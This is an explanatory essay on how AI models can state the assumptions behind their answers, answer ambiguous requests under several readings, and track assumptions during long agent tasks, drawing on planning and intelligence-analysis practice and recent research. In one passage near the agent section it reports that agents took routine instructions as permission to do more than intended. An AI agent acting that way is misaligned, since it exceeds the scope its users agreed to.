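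The advice to the passenger has the same structure. The data are that the passenger takes the train to work, and the warrant is that commuters usually make far more than 50 journeys a year. The advice fails if this commuter works mostly from home, which is a rebuttal. It also fails if the passenger does not commute at all, because the model only assumed that piece of data. Ben's objection is to the rule that the cheaper ticket is the better one, which he may reject even if he accepts every figure. A different sentence would help the user raise each of these objections, so the model should first work out whether it has guessed a fact, overlooked an exception or chosen a standard for the user.

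### When the fare varies too

So far the threshold of 50 has relied on a fare of $12. For a pass that costs $600 and a fare of *f* dollars, it is:

*threshold = 600 / f*

| One-way fare | Journeys at which the pass and single tickets cost the same |
|---|---|
| $8 | 75 |
| $10 | 60 |
| $12 | 50 |
| $15 | 40 |
| $20 | 30 |

If the model knows only that the fare is between $10 and $15, the threshold lies between 40 and 60 journeys. Whatever the exact fare, the pass is cheaper for anyone who makes more than 60 journeys, and single tickets are cheaper for anyone who makes fewer than 40. The model needs to mention the fare only to passengers who might make between 40 and 60.

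If the fare rises from $12 to $15 after six months and the passenger travels evenly throughout the year, the average fare is $13.50 and the threshold falls to 600 / 13.5, or about 44 journeys. A passenger who would pay up to $120 extra for convenience also has a lower threshold, because the pass then needs to replace only $480 worth of single tickets, or 40 journeys at $12 each.

A model could explain all this to the user, but there is usually a simpler way to put it. Since the number of journeys multiplied by the fare is what the passenger spends, the model can state the threshold as a sum of money:

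> The pass is cheaper if you would otherwise spend more than $50 a month on single tickets, averaged over the next twelve months.

This version holds for any fare, and a passenger can check it against a bank statement if next year will be like the last. It also covers two assumptions from the earlier table in one sentence, without mentioning jobs or student discounts. A passenger who leaves their job after four months would spend $360 on 30 journeys, an average of $30 a month, and a student making 90 journeys at $6 would average $45 a month. Both are below the threshold. The passenger still has to remember that they may leave the job, so a model with some reason to expect this should say "including any months when you may not be travelling".

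Some conditions that would change the answer are events. Planners who use RAND's method define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption is failing. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Royal Dutch/Shell, an oil company that was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, but prices could fall sharply if Western Europe dropped its informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of its oil and gas markets. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead a political opening in the Soviet Union, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise they could then watch for.

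Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, but admit that this is often difficult. Participants at a workshop on the Army's future could not find any single incident that would clearly show that the United States was giving up its role in keeping world order. A chatbot's user has an easier task because most of the relevant events happen in their own life. "If you change jobs, compare the prices again before you renew" names an event that the passenger cannot miss, while "Check again if your circumstances change" is too vague to act on.

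### When a value decides the answer

Suppose a user asks which of two diary apps to choose. One copies every entry to the company's servers, so the diary survives if the phone is lost. The other keeps the diary on the phone, where no company can read it. The choice depends on how much the user cares about privacy, and no number of diary entries would settle it. The model can still tell the user what would change its answer:

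> I'd use the app with online copies. I'm assuming that losing the diary would be worse for you than having someone else read it. If having someone else read it would be worse, I'd use the app that keeps it on your phone.

This condition works because it compares two specific outcomes. "I'm assuming you care about privacy" would not help, because almost everyone would agree without learning which app suits them. The model could add the odds of a data breach and of a lost phone, but even with exact figures, the user would still have to decide how bad each would be.

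People often form a preference while answering, so the model's question should not favour one side. A model that contrasts "losing years of precious memories" with "a small privacy risk" will probably get the answer it suggested. The model should also check whether the user has to choose. It can look up whether the first app uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles the entries so that even the company cannot read them. If the app does, most of the conflict disappears.

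Attitudes to risk fall in between. A model may know that a later train leaves a 10% chance of missing a connection, but not how much risk the traveller would accept. Few people could name a percentage. They do know what they are travelling for, so the model can use the purpose of the trip as the condition:

> I'd take the 9:40, which gives you an extra hour at home. You'd have about a 10% chance of missing the connection, so the 8:40 is better if being late would have serious consequences, as it would for a job interview.

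### Separating evidence from assumptions

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 to make intelligence reports more rigorous. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

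Under the directive, analysts should clearly distinguish the information they have from what they assume or conclude. They should state an assumption when an argument hinges on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, which developments would alter their judgment. A model can do all of this in a short reply:

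> You mentioned you take the train to work, so I'm assuming you'll make more than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months. If so, I recommend the yearly pass. If not, single tickets at $12 each will cost less.

The first clause reports what the user said, and the second states what the model inferred from it. If the user has since started working from home, they can see which of the two is out of date. US military planning doctrine makes a similar distinction. It defines a fact as information known to be true and an assumption as a supposition (Marshall, 2011, *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*).

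A precise figure can make an estimate look like a fact. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which is a judgment because nobody counted the tanks directly. If a model estimates from a user's calendar that they will make 412 train journeys next year, it should write "about 400, going by your calendar", because the exact number would suggest that the user or the railway had supplied it.

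ODNI also requires analysts to express probability in fixed terms, so "likely" always means 55% to 80%. A chatbot's user rarely needs a probability for the model's assumption about them. The passenger already knows whether they commute, so the model's estimate of 70% doesn't help them choose a ticket. Probabilities are more useful for things the user cannot know, such as the chance of missing a connection.

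### Where to put the statement and how to word it

ODNI tells analysts to present their main message first. This also suits most chat replies, since users want an answer, but a user who stops after the first sentence will miss an assumption stated later. In a short reply, the model can avoid this by putting the condition in the advice itself, as in "Buy the yearly pass if you expect to make more than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months." Anyone who copies that sentence into a message to their partner also copies the condition.

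In a long answer, the assumption should usually come first. A runner who asks for a training plan may get a twelve-week plan meant for someone who can already run five kilometres. If they can't, they should find out before reading it. In code, the best place for the assumption is next to the line that depends on it, as in OpenAI's example of a comment about where a program will run.

The stated assumption should be specific enough for the user to disagree with. An occasional traveller has nothing to object to in "Based on typical usage", because they may not know what is typical. But an assumption can also be more specific than the answer requires. "I'm assuming you travel to the office five days a week" may prompt a correction from someone who goes in four days a week, even though the pass is cheaper for them too. Stating the threshold of 50 journeys instead avoids such corrections.

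Users can generally check an assumed fact more easily than an assumed aim, which they may accept without much thought. When the answer depends on the aim, the model should say what the user would give up by acting on it. For a passenger who expects to make 40 journeys, it could write: "Single tickets would save you $120 over the year, but you'd have to buy one for every journey. If you'd pay $120 to avoid that, the pass is the better choice." The passenger is more likely to recognise their own preference in this than in a general remark about saving money.

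Correcting the assumption should take the user as little effort as possible. The best method is to include the other answer, so the user doesn't need to reply. If that answer is too long, the model can say what information it needs, as in "Tell me how far you can run now and I'll adjust the first four weeks." The user can then reply with one number and knows which part of the plan will change. "Let me know if any of this is wrong" leaves the user to work out what the model got wrong and what to tell it.

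Stated assumptions could become boilerplate that people learn to skip. Intelligence reports show that this can happen. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. ODNI warns analysts against using boilerplate to explain whether a judgment has changed since an earlier report.

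A model can catch the worst vague caveats by checking whether they would fit a different answer equally well. "Individual circumstances may vary" would fit almost any answer, so the model should delete it. Specific statements can also become tiresome if every reply begins with "I'm assuming". The selection procedure helps prevent this, because many answers have no assumption that passes it. For example, someone who has just said they commute by train 230 days a year doesn't need to be told about the 50-journey threshold.

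The objection is partly right, since a hurried user may overlook even a well-written condition. This is another reason for the model to ask what the user wants when a mistake would be serious.

### Three weak statements and how to improve them

The first example answers a user who asked how long to boil an egg:

> Boil it for ten minutes. Cooking times may vary according to personal preference.

The second sentence is true, but it does not say which preference matters or what to do about it. The model can replace it with the assumption and the other answer:

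> Boil it for about ten minutes, assuming you want a firm yolk. For a runny yolk, take it out after six.

The next reply has the opposite fault:

> I recommend the yearly pass. I'm assuming that you pay the full adult fare, commute on weekdays, and will keep your job and not move house. I'm also assuming that fares will not fall, that the pass is valid on your route, and that saving money is your priority.

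Every item is relevant, but the passenger cannot tell which are likely to be wrong or what would follow if they were. Validity on the route is something the model should have checked itself. The remaining items mostly affect how much the passenger would spend on single tickets, so one condition can replace them:

> The yearly pass is worth buying if you'd otherwise spend an average of more than $50 a month on single tickets over the next year. It is valid on your route at all times.

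A second objection to a list like the original is that a model can use stated assumptions to shift blame. If the passenger loses money, the developer can point out that the reply mentioned keeping the same job, so the list protects the developer more than the user. ODNI addresses a similar temptation among analysts, who are not supposed to avoid difficult judgments to reduce their risk of being wrong.

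RAND's method suggests a fair way to divide responsibility between the model and the user. Dewar and colleagues hold planners responsible for identifying foreseeable events that could upset a plan, and leaders responsible for deciding what to do about them. Planners need the leaders' agreement to drop an important assumption from the list. By analogy, the model is responsible for looking up what it can, choosing a sensible reading of the request and pointing out the assumption most likely to cause harm. The user is responsible for facts about their own life and what they want. If the model writes "I'm assuming you have checked that these two medicines are safe together", it shifts its share of the work to someone who probably asked because they could not check this themselves.

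A model should not treat a user's silence as confirmation of an assumption. If the model writes "I'm assuming you commute" and the user doesn't object, the model still should not save the commute as something the user said.

In the last example, a user has asked for a dessert without added sugar:

> Since you have diabetes, here is a dessert that won't raise your blood sugar much.

The user may be cooking for a guest, looking after their teeth or simply dislike sweet food. Even if the guess is right, they may not want the word "diabetes" on a screen that other people can see. The recipe depends on what the dessert may contain, so the model can state its assumption about that and leave the reason alone:

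> This dessert has no added sugar, but it contains fruit and flour. If you also need to limit carbohydrates, I can suggest something else.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells analysts to include information that identifies a person only when a specific analytic purpose requires it. A model can apply the same rule to its guesses about a user's income, weight, religion or relationships, and mention them only when the answer requires it. "I kept the ingredients under $10" is less presumptuous than "since money is tight", and easier to correct.

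Sometimes the answer depends on a private fact about the user. A model that suggests ibuprofen for a headache has to consider pregnancy, but it can write "If you are or might be pregnant, ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it", which makes no claim about whether the user is pregnant. If the user mentioned diabetes earlier and the model relied on that, it can refer to "the dietary needs you mentioned", and it should answer fully if the user asks what it relied on.

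### Whether these practices improve judgment

Planners and analysts adopted these methods mainly because they seemed sensible. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and offers cases instead. In late 2000, RAND's method revealed that a manufacturing company's plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that a plan depends on and that could prove wrong. These accounts come from the method's developer and do not show how the organisations would have fared without it.

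The intelligence agencies have more data, but most of it measures whether reports follow the rules, not whether their conclusions were right. Evaluators score a sample of reports on a four-point scale against ODNI's standards, which include stating assumptions. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, writes that the standards have steadily improved the rigour of reports as measured by these scores. He adds that even supporters regard the standards as necessary but insufficient for good analysis. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, points out that the evaluations do not try to assess accuracy.

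The scores may also depend on who awards them. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports two controlled experiments that found practical limits to how reliably people can apply the criteria. *Better together* argues that reliable scoring requires several people to work together. Developers grading how well a model states its assumptions should therefore be wary of relying on a single rater.

Artner and colleagues looked for evidence on structured techniques as a group, including the key assumptions check. In 2014 they interviewed staff at US intelligence agencies and found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. In their own small review, the minority of reports that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, though the reasoning was not always clear to the reader. This does not prove that the techniques helped, because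 analysts who choose them may be more careful anyway.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view, could leave people more confident in their original opinion. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if analysts treat them as a box-checking exercise.

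*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a more rigorous test of a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts who use it score how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use either this technique or any approach they liked. Everyone estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

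The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which facts were informative, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Mandel and colleagues had expected no improvement, because the technique ignores evidence that supports an explanation and does not make analysts consider how common each tribe is. Those faults are specific to this technique, so we can infer little from the result about checking assumptions, except that people can identify the facts that matter and still reach a worse conclusion.

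A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they were consistent and added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%. When a model ranks assumptions, it could similarly estimate several times how likely each one is to be wrong and average the results.

All of these studies concern the person who does the analysis. A stated assumption in a chat is instead meant to let the reader spot a mistake that the model cannot see, and none of the studies measured whether readers did so. Dewar and colleagues thought that only following a competing plan in parallel could test a planning method, which few organisations can afford. A chatbot's developer can make the equivalent comparison cheaply by giving people with the same question replies that differ only in the stated assumption.

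## Answering under several readings at once

A stated assumption works best when one reading is clearly more likely than the others. If two readings are equally likely, half of users have to notice the assumption and correct it. The model can avoid this by answering both readings in one reply.

### When several answers are worth the extra length

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, compare a guess, a list of answers and a question by scoring the conversation that each leads to:

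*score = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer*

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and α and β are the points deducted for each question and each word. In one of their examples, a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. Suppose a right answer has an accuracy of 100 and a wrong one 0, each answer takes ten words, α is 20 and β is 0.7. If the user is equally likely to mean either team, guessing scores 50 − 7 = 43 on average, giving both answers scores 100 − 14 = 86, and asking first scores 100 − 20 − 7 = 73. Each of the other rows in the table changes one feature of this case.

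| Situation | Guess | Give every answer | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings | 43 | **86** | 73 |
| Six equally likely readings | 10 | 58 | **73** |
| Two equally likely readings, 50 words per answer | 15 | 30 | **45** |
| Two readings, one of them 95% likely | **88** | 86 | 73 |

A list is therefore best when there are few readings, the answers are short and no reading is clearly the most likely. With these numbers, a list is better than a clarifying question when there are up to three readings. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of questions about images, uses the same limit. Its target response is to give every answer when two or three readings are plausible, and to ask when the ambiguity is greater.

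The burden of a longer reply depends on the device. Someone can skim two answers on a large screen but has to listen to both on a voice assistant. Berant and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to take numerical penalties for such burdens into account. When they raised the penalty per word from 0.1 to 5, the share of its replies that contained several answers fell from 29% to 9%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the penalties in its prompt but had no such training, gave several answers in 67% of its replies at the lowest penalty and still in 58% at the highest. It could supply more of the correct answers than Gemma, but it scored lower on ambiguous questions, largely because it gave several answers too often.

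### Blended answers and separate pairs

Researchers have tried two ways of presenting several answers. *AmbigQA* (2020) has a model list each answer with a version of the question slightly reworded to fit it. *ASQA* (2022) has it write one paragraph that covers every answer. ASQA draws on 7,207 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which have 2 to 46 readings each, but leaves out the 417 with more than six because that many answers would be hard to fit into a coherent paragraph.

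An example from Saparina and Lapata shows what a paragraph can hide. A user who is reading about Silesia, a region of Central Europe, has asked when Bohemia ruled it, and now asks what other state did. A blended answer might be:

> Greater Moravia ruled Silesia in the 9th century, and the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire ruled it later.

Every name is right, but the reply doesn't mention Bohemia, so a user who wants to know which state came next has to work it out. Separate pairs attach each answer to a reading:

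> - Before Bohemia: Greater Moravia
> - After Bohemia: the early Polish state
> - In the 14th century: the Holy Roman Empire

Blending the readings fails altogether for the database request about horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget. Suppose the database holds horror films that cost $5 million, $20 million and $40 million, and thrillers that cost $20 million and $60 million. If the budget applies to both genres, the answer is two films. If it applies only to the thrillers, the answer is four films, the three horror films and one thriller. The longer list already includes both films on the shorter one, so merging them would produce the longer list again. The response would appear to cover both readings but would rest on the unstated assumption that the budget applies only to thrillers.

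### Labelling each answer with a condition

A label is useful only if it shows why the answers differ. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a label a condition. Its dataset, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used to test REVOIR, includes a question about when the United States left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if the user means the end of domestic exchange of dollars for gold, 1968 if they mean the end of the legal requirement to back the currency with gold reserves, and 1971 if they mean the end of international exchange.

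Another question asks whether Kansas City or St. Louis is bigger. Kansas City has more people within the city limits, but Greater St. Louis has the larger metropolitan area. One model gave the condition "Influence of both cities in their respective metropolitan areas", which doesn't help anyone choose between the two answers.

To build the dataset, Li and colleagues first had GPT-4o remove questions whose readings did not lead to meaningfully different answers. It then drafted conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages and cited the passages that supported them. Four PhD students and two research assistants checked the drafts and returned faulty ones with comments. The first drafts were satisfactory for 40% of the questions, and two more rounds of feedback raised this to 85%.

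In the test, eight models received each question with its passages and had to write up to five conditions, an answer for each, and the numbers of the supporting passages. Another model graded the answers against the annotated ones on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers also used a prompt that asked only for an answer and one that supplied the annotated conditions.

The average score was 0.20 with the ordinary prompt, 0.32 when the models wrote their own conditions and 0.39 when they received the annotated ones. The ordinary prompt calls for one answer while the dataset lists several, so a reply that was right under one reading probably lost marks for leaving out the others. The gains therefore don't show that stating conditions makes a model more factually accurate.

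GPT-4o did best, rising from 0.26 to 0.56 with its own conditions and to 0.57 with the annotated ones. Its lead is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had drafted the annotated conditions. The other seven models averaged 0.28 with their own conditions and 0.36 with the annotated ones, which suggests that finding the right conditions was part of their difficulty.

### Training a model to list the readings

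Saparina and Lapata train a model to find the readings for itself, using reinforcement learning. The method has six steps:

1. Collect requests together with all their valid answers. Nobody has to write out the readings or any clarifying questions.
2. Tell the model to consider what the user might mean, then write between one and five readings, each with its answer.
3. Have the model reply to the same request 16 times.
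4. Match the answers in each reply to the valid ones. Each valid answer can count only once, so repeating it earns nothing. A database query matches if it returns the right result, and a text answer gets partial credit for shared words.
5. Give each reply a reward, using one formula for ambiguous requests and another for clear ones.
6. Adjust the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

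On an ambiguous request, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the reply covers:

*recall = valid answers covered / all valid answers*

The Silesia question has three valid answers, so a reply that covers two of them earns 2/3. On a clear request, the reward is precision, the share of the reply's answers that are right:

*precision = right answers given / all answers given*

A reply to a clear question that gives four answers, one of them right, earns 1/4. The right answer alone would earn 1.

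A model rewarded only for recall would learn to give five answers to every request, because extra answers wouldn't lower its reward. A reply to the Silesia question with all three valid answers and two wrong ones would still earn the full reward. Only the clear requests discourage extra answers, but too many of them teach the model to leave out valid answers to ambiguous requests. Saparina and Lapata therefore repeat the ambiguous requests until they outnumber the clear ones by three to one. When they skipped this step, the share of ambiguous database requests for which the model found every valid answer fell from 74% to 9%.

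### How well the training worked

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on database requests and, separately, on questions about a passage. They compared it with three alternatives. In the first, they prompted the same model, or a version almost 60 times larger, to list the readings. In the second, they fine-tuned the small model to imitate example replies. In the third, the small model asked a clarifying question, a larger model wrote the replies different users might give, and the small model answered each of them.

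The table gives percentages. "All answers found" is the share of ambiguous requests for which a method found every valid answer.

| Method | All answers found, databases | All answers found, passages | Precision on clear requests, databases | Precision on clear requests, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompted | 3.8 | 45.5 | 18.8 | 40.6 |
| Large model, prompted | 18.3 | 45.5 | 57.8 | 42.1 |
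| Small model, fine-tuned | 58.8 | 20.3 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Small model, trained with rewards | 74.1 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 40.7 |
| Clarifying question, best version | 63.4 | 55.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model trained with rewards found the most answers in both tasks. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning and prompted to list the readings, found every answer for only 16% of the ambiguous database requests. On an unfamiliar set of database requests, the reward-trained model found every answer for 49%, compared with 9% for the fine-tuned model.

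Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that fewer than half of its answers to clear questions about passages were right, so a user would often have to read past interpretations they didn't intend. Saparina and Lapata consider this better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. For everyday questions, it could be as tiresome as needless clarifying questions.

The comparison with clarifying questions is probably biased towards the lists. The model had not been trained to ask questions, and some errors arose because the simulated users did not cover every reading. The best version of the question-asking method also used the reward-trained model to list the readings before asking, so learning to find readings helps with questions too.

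Saparina and Lapata also had three annotators check the labels on 172 pairs of readings and answers, drawn from 60 ambiguous requests. They found the reading compatible with its answer in 90% of judgements for passages and 92% for databases. A compatible label can still be useless for choosing. One of the model's replies to the horror-film request lists five readings, and its queries include one that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers. But the user can't tell from any of the five labels that the budget might apply only to thrillers. One label for the thriller-only query is "horror films and thriller films that have a budget of 20 million", which is as ambiguous as the request. The system could run the queries and merge those with identical results, as Saparina and Lapata suggest, but the user would still not know which reading each list of films was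 based on.

### Models that can compute both answers but give one

Saparina and Lapata conclude that handling ambiguity well takes targeted training. More recent work suggests that current models already have much of the ability. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of a request for the average rental price per day, which can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, while dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental of four days gives $1.50.

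Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests each specified a different calculation, and the third did not say which of the two to use. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to include queries for other readings. The percentages here cover only the sets in which a model answered both specific requests correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers to the third request in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Some replies mentioned the choice but gave only one answer, so the user would have to ask for the other.

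Both research teams tried asking the same model several times to find the missing answers, but it mostly repeated one reading. Xu and colleagues instead use one model call to decide whether the request is ambiguous and list its readings, and a further call to answer each reading. The system then runs the queries and shows identical results only once.

Answering under several readings at once raised the share of ambiguous requests that received every answer by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer, without lowering precision on clear requests. In simulated conversations, users also wrote 35 to 41 fewer messages per 100 requests than when the system asked a clarifying question.

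If the user then picks a reading, the system adds one clause to the original request, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." Existing systems usually rewrite the whole request, which can change a formula or lose a column. Adding a clause instead raised the share of readings with the right result by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

### Where the format fails

Database questions suit this format unusually well because many of their answers are a single number or a short table. Other requests have too many readings to answer them all. About 7% of AmbigQA's questions have more than five, and a complete list of 20 or 40 answers would be hard to search. Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the most likely readings as options and letting the user describe another, which also helps when none of the model's readings is what the user meant.

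When a request for a long report leaves several details open, the number of possible versions grows quickly. For example, a request for a market report might not specify the period, the country, or whether to count sales or profits. With two possibilities for each, there are eight possible reports. The model can write the shared parts once and give alternatives only where the content depends on the missing details. If most of the report depends on them, the model should ask the user first.

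A model can't act on every reading of a request if it can take the action only once. It can run two database queries because neither changes the data, but it can't sensibly send two versions of a resignation letter. It can show the user both versions before sending one, but it then has to wait for a reply, so it is really asking a clarifying question with options.

A user who doesn't work with statistics may not know whether they want "the average of the ratios" or "the ratio of the averages". The model can instead label each answer by its consequence, such as "every film counts equally" or "longer rentals count for more". If the user still can't choose, perhaps because a manager asked for the figure, the model should recommend one and explain why.

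Even so, such users may find a list easier than a question. A user who hasn't read the passage about Silesia may not know which century to name, but may recognise the state they wanted when they see it. Saparina and Lapata did not test which format people prefer, or whether that depends on the task and the user's expertise.

### Whether a list avoids commitment

A model that lists every possibility can hardly be wrong, and the recall reward encourages this by not penalising extra answers. A user who wanted advice may feel that the model has left them to answer the question themselves. But each pair still makes a claim that could be false. For example, "If you expect to make more than 50 journeys, the pass is cheaper" gives a figure that the passenger can check.

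Whether a list of conditional answers is evasive depends mostly on who can find out which condition holds. Passengers know roughly how often they travel, so they can choose from a list organised by number of journeys. "Buy the pass if it is valid at rush hour, and single tickets if it isn't" leaves them to check something the model should have checked. "Take the medicine if it will work for you" is worse, because nobody can know that in advance. The model should instead estimate how likely the medicine is to work and make a recommendation.

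When the answer depends on what the user values, such as whether convenience is worth an extra $120, the model can give both answers, but choosing between them would mean deciding for the user.

A list can also hide the model's estimate of which reading is more likely, because people may take equal space to mean equal odds. If nine in ten people who ask about Louisville's championships mean the men's team, the model should give the men's total first and identify the team. The women's total can follow in a few words. The system designed by Xu and colleagues presents results this way, giving one answer in full and then a sentence that explains the choice and gives the other result.

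## Assumptions in long tasks carried out by agents

An agent that works for hours usually has to pick one interpretation of the request and build on it. A wrong assumption can spoil all the later work that relies on it, and the user may be away while this happens. Some actions, such as sending an email, are impossible to undo.

Longer tasks contain more assumptions. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) studied 180 programs that language models had written from vague requests. The programs averaged only about 11 lines, but each contained about 3.8 assumptions on average, such as how to handle invalid input. If every assumption had an independent 90% chance of being right, a program with four would match what the user wanted 66% of the time, and a project with 20 would do so only 12% of the time. Real assumptions are often related and many are harmless, so these figures only illustrate how quickly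 the risk grows.

### Keeping track of assumptions

An agent can limit the damage with a five-step procedure:

1. Before starting, write a plan that states the load-bearing assumptions, and invite the user to correct them.
2. Keep a list of assumptions, and add each new one with its date and source.
3. Mark which steps of the work depend on which assumption.
4. Stop for confirmation before any step that is costly or irreversible.
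5. Deliver the result together with the assumptions that nobody has confirmed.

Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that emails 40 managers their teams' monthly spending on train tickets. The request doesn't specify whether a December purchase for a January trip counts towards December or January. The agent assumes that tickets count in the month of purchase, and plans ten steps:

| Step | Relies on | Depends on the assumption |
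|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the ticket records | Nothing earlier | No |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Step 1 | No |
| 3. Assign each ticket to a team | Step 2 | No |
| 4. Add up each team's spending by month | Step 3 and the assumption | Yes |
| 5. Compare the totals with the budget | Step 4 | Yes |
| 6. Write the text of the email | Nothing earlier | No |
| 7. Insert the figures into the email | Steps 5 and 6 | Yes |
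| 8. Test the totals | Step 4 | Yes |
| 9. Schedule the email for each month | Nothing earlier | No |
| 10. Email the 40 managers | Steps 7, 8 and 9 | Yes |

The plan could tell the user:

> I'll count each ticket in the month someone bought it. If you count by date of travel, I need to know before I start step 4, because half the steps depend on which date I use. I'll show you a sample email before I send any.

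On the second day, the agent finds tickets without a team code and has to make another assumption. Its list might then look like this:

| Date | Assumption | Source | Steps affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Tickets count in the month of purchase | Agent's guess | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | Unconfirmed |
| March 3 | Tickets without a team code belong to head office | Agent's guess | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | Confirmed by the user on March 4 |

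It helps to record early where each assumption came from. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a set of 40 practices for writing instructions for coding agents, warns that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions were the developer's. Recording the date of each assumption helps the agent see whether a later instruction has replaced it.

If the user doesn't reply to the plan, the agent can do steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 first, because the month of purchase makes no difference to them. It can then do steps 4, 5, 7 and 8, which it can redo if necessary. It should wait for an answer before step 10.

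The plan should also cover what the agent may do, because an agent can misjudge its permission as well as the user's aim. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than the people giving them intended. Under principles OpenAI added to its Model Spec in September 2025, an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, including costs, and should prefer reversible actions.

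### When the mistake comes to light

Suppose the finance department actually counts tickets by date of travel. How many steps the agent must redo depends on when someone points this out and on whether the agent marked which steps depend on its assumption. If it didn't, it has to redo or recheck everything from step 4 onwards.

| When the user corrects the assumption | Steps to redo with dependencies marked | Steps to redo without them |
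|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 0 | 0 |
| After step 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Before step 10 | 4 | 6 |
| After step 10 | 5 | 7 |

If someone finds the mistake after step 10, the agent also has to send 40 corrections, and some managers may already have acted on the wrong figures. Stopping to show the user a sample email would avoid this if they notice that a January trip is missing from January's total.

Step 8 would not catch the mistake, because the agent based the tests on the same assumption as the program. The program therefore passes them even though its totals are wrong.

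### Why early assumptions persist

An agent may keep relying on an assumption after receiving information that contradicts it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one detail at a time. In one example, the user asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably calculate three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so he gains only 12.

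Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the details were revealed gradually, but by only about 5% when the same details were listed in one message. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. Their results also became erratic, and good and bad attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

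When the simulated user restated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same details in a new conversation. The earlier messages, which included the model's own wrong answers, presumably caused the 14-point gap. An agent that learns of a wrong assumption may therefore do better to start a new conversation from a corrected list of assumptions than to continue the old one.

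Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the tasks with newer models. GPT-5.2's average score fell from over 90% to 48.5%. They still consider early assumptions a rational default, since people usually want a provisional answer. They think the trouble arises because the simulated users add details without objecting to the model's mistakes, and the model takes the next message as approval. A real user who read "three hours" might object.

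Liu and colleagues use a second model to rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request. It follows rules drawn from earlier failures, such as treating a solution as unsatisfactory until the user approves it. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. By the last message the simulated user has normally revealed everything, so a model that handled corrections better could also succeed. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models cannot close the gap, because the conversation leaves out information about what the user wants, but this applies mainly to the early messages.

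### Finding and repairing the wrong assumption

After a late failure, an agent may know that the result is wrong but not which assumption caused it. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, estimate this with a method called Loci. In their example, a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, a departure before 6 p.m. Suppose it has also recorded a limit of $300, and the traveller rejects the flight it proposes. Loci considers every other flight and works out which recorded limits would have to be wrong if the traveller wanted that one. If exactly one limit is wrong and all the flights are equally likely:

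*chance that a limit is wrong = flights that break only that limit / flights that break exactly one limit*

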